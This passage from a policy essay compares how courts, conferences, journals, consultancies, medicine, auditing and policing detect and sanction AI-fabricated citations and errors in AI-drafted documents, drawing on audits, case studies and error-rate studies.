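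Finding the fakes has rarely led anyone to correct them. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. About 45 papers had received a correction, a retraction or some other response. Corrections take time and some papers were only weeks old, but the older ones had been available for up to three years. Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking.

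The delay could affect patients. Review articles, which doctors and guideline writers use to get an overview of the evidence, had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers. The University of Eastern Finland reports that other articles had already cited some of the fake references in the surgery paper.

### What audits found at machine-learning conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. Several groups have now scanned those papers.

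GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its software flagged references it couldn't verify, and its staff then examined each one. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyses the results, reports 100 invented references in 53 papers. Three to five reviewers had read each of those papers.

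Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, scanned the same conference with their own tool, RefChecker, and got a much higher figure. About one in twenty papers had at least two references that were probably hallucinated, and the share was similar at USENIX Security, a security conference. Sakai and colleagues covered the language processing conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and confirmed each case by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) looked at research on computing education, including the 2026 SIGCSE technical symposium.

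| Audit | Papers | Share with invented references |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | about 5% with two or more |
| *GhostCite* | Eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | 1.07% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2024 | 0.28% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | 2.59% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE 2026 | 2.3% |

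The two NeurIPS results are hard to reconcile. Russinovich and colleagues required two bad references before counting a paper, which should have produced a lower share than GPTZero's, but theirs was almost five times as high. This is partly because they also counted real titles with badly wrong author lists. False alarms may also have contributed. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checkers on 104 references that they had verified themselves. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 bad ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Russinovich and colleagues used a narrower definition and a second search, so their false-alarm rate should be much lower, but the test shows why a person has to check what the software flags.

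Sakai and colleagues show how much that step matters. Their software flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers, but only 295 of those papers contained an invented one. About 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with 77% of papers with four or more. A court clerk could likewise start with the briefs that have several flagged citations.

The scans are cheap. Russinovich and colleagues spent about four cents a paper to scan one conference's papers. At that price, scanning all 2.5 million papers in the *Lancet* audit would cost about $100,000, not counting the cost of reviewing the alarms.

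### What happens to the authors

The toughest enforcement so far came from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the conference of the same name. Reviewers for ACL 2026 spotted many non-existent references, and the organisers rejected those submissions. The organisers then ran software on the final versions of accepted papers, and they and senior reviewers checked everything it flagged. More than 100 accepted papers cited literature that didn't exist. ACL rejected them all without asking whether a person or a model had invented the references, even though some authors had probably already booked their travel. The authors can resubmit, but they have to start the normal process from the beginning.

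ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, makes authors disclose their use of language models and answer for the output. It rejects papers whose authors used a model extensively without disclosing it. GPTZero's head told Fortune (2026) that ICLR has hired the company to check future submissions for fabricated citations. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lets organisers keep a list of people who broke its general ethics rules and share it with other conferences and journals that ask. That could stop a repeat offender from moving to another conference.

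arXiv threatens people instead of papers. An author can lose the right to post there for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked a model's output, such as an invented reference or a leftover comment from the chatbot. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced this on the social network X. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv regards it as stricter enforcement of existing standards. After the year is up, some authors may post only work that has passed peer review, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

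arXiv normally holds all the co-authors responsible, as US courts do with everyone who signs a brief. It makes an exception for physics collaborations with thousands of members, and lets the collaboration find and punish whoever posted the paper. The logic is the same as in *Lexos*, where the junior associate received only a public admonishment, except that arXiv has no hearing at which to sort out who did what.

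arXiv doesn't appear to have published a count of suspensions, so it is unclear how often it uses this power. The research-integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* doubted that the ban could be enforced. The difficulty is finding invented references, which are easy to prove once found. arXiv has a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers, but its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that such tools go out of date quickly as authors react to them. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports that arXiv has also limited each author to two papers a month since 1 October 2026. The limit requires no detection, but it also applies to careful authors.

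Journals and book publishers can retract a work after publication. Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature withdrew because it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article it retracted after reports that 12 of its 14 references did not exist. Those were easy decisions, but a typical affected paper has one or two fakes among about 50 references. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) describes disagreement among computer scientists about whether such a paper should be rejected, retracted or corrected.

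Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic penalties because an author may have copied a fake reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a chatbot. Yin found that Google Scholar already lists a growing number of apparently nonexistent works because other papers cite them. This possibility is a fair objection to accusing an author of using AI, but a weaker defence of the author, who still cited a paper without opening it, just as the lawyers in *Lnu* cited cases they hadn't read.

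### Which arrangement catches more

| Condition | Courts | Scientific publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative record | Commercial databases are good, free US ones have gaps | Free and broad, but invented entries are getting in |
| Motive to check | Opponents, and judges who need the law to be right | Little before publication, unless the publisher scans |
| Named person | Everyone who signs | Every listed author |
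| Open to inspection | To the opponent always, to the public often for a fee | To anyone, if the paper is open access |
| Power to question and punish | Sworn answers, fines, referrals | Rejection, retraction or suspension, but no sworn answers |
| Published findings | Rulings that often explain the error | Error rates and retraction notices, rarely the cause |

Scanning every document should catch far more nonexistent references than waiting for an opponent to find them. A single software scan at ACL 2026 found such references in more than 100 papers that reviewers had approved. Courts can't show a comparable result. Without the scan, publishing probably does worse than the courts, because a reviewer can recommend a paper without looking at its references, whereas an opponent has to answer a brief.

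Courts are better placed than scientific publishing to catch citations to real sources that don't say what the author claims, because an opposing lawyer has to read the main cases to answer them. The scans at conferences and in the *Lancet* audit don't check for this error, which Yin considers more common in science than invented references. Systematic reviews have found mistakes of some kind in about a quarter of references in medical journals, so a clean scan is poor evidence that a paper's references are sound.

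Judges are also better than conferences at finding out what happened. Sandeep Seth had to tell the court in *Lexos* what he had typed into ChatGPT. ACL rejected more than 100 papers without publishing a similar account for any of them, so it can't say how many of the references came from a chatbot and how many from a faulty database. Conferences can't take sworn evidence, but they could require authors to explain what happened before resubmitting, and few would refuse.

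### Which arrangement changes behaviour

Nobody has shown that penalties reduce invented references in either field. The *Lancet* data stop in February 2026. Papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so most of the latest ones were submitted in 2025, too early to show much effect from rules that conferences and arXiv adopted or tightened this year.

The incentives can still be compared. A paper in Sakai and colleagues' sample had about 42 references, so looking them all up at a minute each takes roughly 40 minutes. Suppose a rejection costs the author 100 hours of delay and extra work, and an unchecked paper has a 2.6% chance of containing an invented reference, the rate found for 2025. If the conference scans every paper and rejects each one with a fake, skipping the check costs on average

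$$0.026 \times 100 \text{ hours} = 2.6 \text{ hours}$$

which is much more than 40 minutes. If the conference acted as rarely as biomedical publishers, in 1.6% of known cases, the average cost would be about two and a half minutes. The 100 hours is a guess, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 16 to make checking worthwhile at the publishers' rate. An author who takes references straight from a chatbot runs a much higher risk than 2.6%, and so has more to gain from checking.

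Biomedical publishing had the record, the openness, the named authors and, after May, the published findings, but almost nothing happened to the papers. A journal that retracts a paper has to admit that its own review failed, and no judge requires it to respond. ACL had no opposing parties either, but it paid for a check and refused to publish papers that failed. This supports treating a checker and a body willing to act as essential, and public findings as merely helpful.

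Routinely scanning papers for fabricated citations before publication, and normally rejecting those that contain them, therefore looks more likely to change what authors do than occasional large fines like those courts impose. It would work best if authors knew about the scan in advance and the submission page had a checker, so that honest authors could correct their mistakes before facing rejection.

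ACL also has enough papers to test whether this works. If the share of submissions with an invented reference fell from 2.6% to 1.3%, a sample of about 1,800 papers from each year would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and ACL published 4,510 papers in 2025. The organisers would have to scan papers as they arrive, because the scan removes the fakes before the proceedings appear, so the rate in the published papers would fall even if authors were as careless as before.

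## Applying the approach in consulting, medicine, auditing and policing

Conferences can scan papers for invented references because free databases list almost everything a scientist might cite. Consultants, doctors, auditors and police officers also use AI to draft documents that other people rely on. But no database covers most of what they write, and much of it is confidential.

### Consulting: an academic does the opponent's work

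In December 2024 the Australian employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte finished its report in July 2025, and the department published it on its website. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told journalists about errors in the report, including references to papers that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

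Emails released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a journalist sent it four suspect references from the report on 22 August. Two were books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had written neither. The third was a journal article that did not appear to exist. The fourth was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title to support a point about software design. According to the journalist's email, the article criticises overly restrictive welfare conditions. The report therefore had the same mix of invented and misrepresented sources as many court filings.

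Deloitte explained the cause of the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Australian Department of Finance later released. Deloitte staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte had trained the staff to check AI output against the sources, but their review corrected only some of the errors. Most court rulings give far less detail about the AI tools used.

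In its letter, Deloitte also said it had told the employment department what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, replied that nobody had told the department that AI was responsible. The department had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code. Rishniw demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract, and Deloitte repaid it. In a press release, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Australian Greens called for a full refund and said the finance department had learned of the errors from the media. That December, officials were reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved government supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

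The Deloitte case met several of the six conditions. Anyone could look up the references, the report carried Deloitte's name, and the client could demand money back. But nobody involved had a strong motive to look for errors. Rishniw wrote that the false references put the reputations of both Deloitte and the department at risk. A client that has published an error shares the embarrassment when it is exposed, whereas an opponent in court gains by exposing it. Rudge, who had no stake in the contract, could check the report only because it was public, so the same errors in a confidential report might never have been found.

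The government has since tightened its contracts. The Australian Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel* (2026), a guide for agencies that hire consultants, describes forms on which the agency decides whether to allow AI. It also warns that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive. According to an undated notice from the department, if the agency allows AI, the consultant must use only approved systems, check their output and keep detailed records of their use. The notice doesn't mention Deloitte. The Oberon Review reports that a separate government plan adds clauses that keep contractors fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

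The duty to keep records is the most useful of these terms, because an agency that finds an error can trace it without relying on the consultant's memory. The duty to check output adds less, since Deloitte's own policy already required that. Agencies would do better to check some references themselves before paying. If one reference in ten is invented, an agency that looks up 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one invented reference (1 − 0.9²⁰), and at a minute each the check takes 20 minutes.

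### Medicine: nothing to look up

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the clinical note. The doctor edits the draft and signs it, and other staff may later rely on the note to choose a treatment.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in AI-drafted notes during a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated its drafts of 356 of them. The doctors also judged how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

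| Problem in the draft | Share of the 356 notes |
|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18% |
| Contained something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed real remarks by mistake | 9.3% |
| Contained at least one error with a risk of serious harm | 5.3% |

One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. Another wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes. Omissions were the most common problem, and a search for false statements would miss them.

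The doctors who had seen the patients caught all of these errors, usually within a few hours of the appointment. They knew what had been said, but nobody checked their ratings against a recording, so the study could not count errors they missed. The doctors had also volunteered for the pilot, and the software is now more than two years old.

Of the 960 notes for which the software company supplied editing data, doctors signed 14.9% without changing a word. They weren't necessarily careless, since the doctors found no problem in 68% of the drafts they rated. But a regulator can't tell from an unedited note whether the doctor read it.

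A court's approach works poorly here for three reasons:

- **Confidentiality.** Outsiders like Rudge can't browse medical notes, and publishing the errors could expose patients.
- **No outside record.** A lawyer can look up a case in Westlaw. No database shows whether a patient mentioned chest pain on a Tuesday afternoon.
- **Early harm.** A judge normally has time to find a fake case before ruling, and an appeals court can reverse a bad ruling. A patient may take the wrong dose the same evening.

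A recording of the appointment would be the obvious substitute for the law report when checking an AI scribe's notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) shows that comparing notes with what was said can reveal errors. When the province chose approved scribes, it gave every bidder the same two simulated appointments, and medical professionals compared the notes with what had been said. All 20 approved products made mistakes. Nine invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed important details about mental health in at least one test. According to CHCH, a local television station, the responsible minister objected that these errors arose in testing, not in use with doctors. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) adds that the findings apply to tools available up to summer 2025.

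Checking a note against a recording can miss errors too. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated appointments in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe copied 11 of them into its notes and the other copied 12. A reviewer who understood only the doctor's language would have heard the same mistakes on the recording and approved the notes. Keeping recordings of every appointment also creates a large store of private information that someone could leak or misuse.

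In medicine, patients are the closest equivalent to an opposing party in court. They were present at the visit, have a strong interest in an accurate note, and in the United States can usually read it online. But they may not notice a wrong dose, or a missing test that they never knew the doctor had considered.

Medical regulators place responsibility on the clinician. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, said in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain accountable for the care they give. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account by clinicians who use a scribe, likewise says the clinician is "fully responsible for what is signed". In Ontario, doctors have guidelines on reviewing AI notes but don't have to confirm in the software that they have reviewed them. The Auditor General recommended adding that step, and the province's purchasing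 agency agreed to explore it.

A confirmation button would make it clearer who was responsible, but doctors could click it without reading, just as lawyers sign certificates without checking. The California pilot gives some reason for doubt, because most doctors rated fewer than the 20 notes requested despite repeated reminders, even though entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds. A hospital could learn more by recording a small random sample of appointments, with patients' permission, and having a second clinician compare the notes with the recordings. It could then delete the recordings.

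### Auditing: inspectors replace the opponent

Auditors check whether a company's financial statements are reliable. Their work is confidential, and the company that pays them usually wants a clean result, so neither side has much reason to look for mistakes. Regulators look for them instead, by inspecting a selection of completed audits.

In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, published what it called the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative AI and agents (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies, as well as correct output that people misuse. Suppose a tool correctly finds and summarises the lease sections in a set of contracts. An auditor who takes the result for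 a summary of the whole contracts could overlook an important obligation.

Under the guidance, firms can test a tool for each intended use before releasing it, including on unusual cases and known weaknesses. They can also train staff, have someone with the right expertise review the output, monitor the tool's performance and retest it after an update. Courts have no comparable process. A judge asks whether the lawyer checked the brief, but nobody has to show that the software was suitable for legal research.

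The firm and the partner in charge of an audit remain fully responsible for the audit's quality, as the Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* explains. British accountancy bodies have since taken the same position on individual accountants, according to ACCA's *AI related risks in audit*.

The United States has less specific guidance. Existing standards still largely govern AI in audits, according to CalCPA, California's accountancy society. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. In November 2025 Christina Ho, a board member, said that the PCAOB had fallen behind and that firms needed clear principles on validating and documenting AI (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). A month later the board's acting chair credited AI with improving risk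 assessment but also raised the problem of overreliance (King & Spalding, *Auditor Liability Bulletin*). The current chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but to do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, 2026).

US audit inspections work whether or not the rules mention AI. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors select audits, read the working papers and question the team. Auditors must keep those papers for seven years, in enough detail for an experienced outsider to follow what they did. The papers thus serve part of the purpose that law reports serve in court. Inspectors check them as a salaried job, whereas opposing lawyers check citations to help win a case.

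Inspecting a random sample of files works well for AI errors that repeat. Suppose a firm uses the same faulty tool on 1,000 audits and it causes a serious error in 10% of them. An inspector who reads 30 files at random has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one affected file (1 − 0.9³⁰). If an auditor makes a mistake in just one of the 1,000 audits, the chance of seeing that file is only 3%. In court, by contrast, an opponent may catch a mistake that occurs only once, but nobody is looking for the same fault across a thousand briefs.

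These figures hold only if the inspector recognises the error. The PCAOB also picks many audits because they look risky, so the share of faulty files it finds doesn't measure the share across all audits.

The PCAOB's staff reported better audit quality across a broad range of firms in 2025, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026). That doesn't show that AI helped or that inspections caught AI's mistakes, and there seem to be no published inspection findings about fabricated AI output. A company may not know that inspectors faulted its audit, because the PCAOB gives the results to the auditor and the company's directors have to ask for them (*Audit Committees*, 2026).

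### Policing: keeping the first draft

Police departments use tools such as Axon's Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The officer edits the draft and signs it. Prosecutors may then use the report to decide on charges, and judges to decide whether an arrest or search was lawful.

In Heber City, Utah, where police were testing such software, a draft report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. A police sergeant told the television station Fox 13 that *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Anyone would notice that mistake, but it would be much harder to notice that a draft had attributed a bystander's words to the suspect.

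Body-camera footage gives the checker a good record of what people said. It is weaker evidence of what an officer smelled, saw outside the frame or believed at the time, and those details can decide whether a search was lawful. An officer who reads a fluent draft first may also remember the event as the draft describes it.

California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, deals with part of this problem. Police agencies must have a policy requiring reports written wholly or partly with AI to say so. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a log of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. The draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement.

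Court disclosure rules usually require only the first of these steps, so the draft and prompts may be gone by the time someone finds a fake case. California's law requires police to keep the evidence before anyone knows whether it will matter. A defence lawyer who obtains the first draft can compare it with the footage and the final report, and ask the officer why a sentence changed or why a false one stayed in.

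Courts have reason not to copy this rule exactly, because a lawyer's drafts can reveal strategy and client secrets. That objection is much weaker for a police report, which is supposed to be a factual account by a public official. A court could still require lawyers to keep their prompts and drafts privately, and order them to hand these over only after a false citation was found.

The law also affects software design. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon had designed Draft One not to save its original drafts. A signature requirement alone would not have changed that. But the record helps only if someone reads it, and most US criminal cases end in guilty pleas, often before the defence has examined every document closely.

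### What carries over

| Condition | Consulting | Medicine | Auditing | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative record | Catalogues for references, little for the analysis | None, unless someone records the appointment | Company records and working papers | Footage, but not of everything the officer noticed |
| Motive to check | Weak for the client; an outsider may step in | The doctor and the patient | Paid inspectors | Defence lawyers |
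| Named person | Usually the firm | The clinician who signs | The partner and the firm | The officer who signs |
| Open to inspection | If the client publishes the report | To the patient and care staff | To the regulator | To the prosecution and often the defence |
| Power to question and punish | The client, through the contract | Licensing boards and courts | The audit regulator | Courts and the police agency |
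| Published findings | Occasional press reports and released letters | Studies and public audits | Inspection reports | Few so far |

Personal responsibility is the easiest part of the courts' approach to apply in other professions. All four professions already expect someone to answer for the finished document, and using AI is no good reason to stop. This responsibility is weakest in consulting, because a firm's name on the cover doesn't show who checked the references. Agencies could fix that by requiring a named partner to sign for the references.

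Other professions can also publish their findings, as courts do, provided they leave out private details. Ontario's auditor described the errors AI scribes made without exposing any real patient, and a medical regulator could likewise publish error rates and anonymised examples. Professional bodies should also name the product and version that made the error, which court rulings usually omit.

Outside the courts, the opponent and the free public record need substitutes, which cost money. Auditing has the best substitute for the opponent, because its inspectors can demand confidential files and don't have to wait for a complaint. Policing has the best substitute for the record, at least in California. Medicine has the greatest need for both, and relies mostly on the busy doctor who signs the note to check it. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians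 to audit their own notes, and described independent validation as difficult, partly because the models are proprietary.

### Makers and buyers

A serious objection is that blaming the signer lets off too lightly the company that made the tool and the organisation that bought it. In Ontario's purchasing process, for example, the accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a bidder's score, while having a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A product could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. Every doctor who chose one of these products then had to catch its errors, although the purchasing agency could have given accuracy far more weight. The agency has agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejected the Auditor General's advice to give accuracy more weight.

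The buyer's choice of tool can matter as much as how carefully thousands of signers check its drafts. If the 5.3% rate of potentially serious errors held for all 7,545 notes in the California pilot, about 400 drafts had one. About 40 would remain if doctors caught 90% of them. A tool with half as many errors would leave 20. To get the same result with the original tool, doctors would have to catch 95%. The 90% is an assumption, but at any catch rate, halving the tool's errors reduces the remaining errors as much as halving the share that doctors miss.

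Signers still need to be responsible, because often only they know what the document should say. Testing a tool before buying it could not have shown that a particular patient didn't have diabetes. But a signer can't retrain a model or see how often it fails for other people, so a regulator that acts only against signers leaves in place the errors a model is most likely to repeat.

Some regulators already address the people who choose or build AI tools, not just those who sign for the output. In April 2025, England's health service told its organisations to use only AI scribes registered as medical devices, although these fall in the lowest-risk class, where makers largely certify their own products. Britain's audit guidance addresses the teams within firms that build and approve tools. Any profession that makes its members sign for AI output could similarly require buyers to test the tool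 on material with known answers, publish the error rate, and test again when the model changes.
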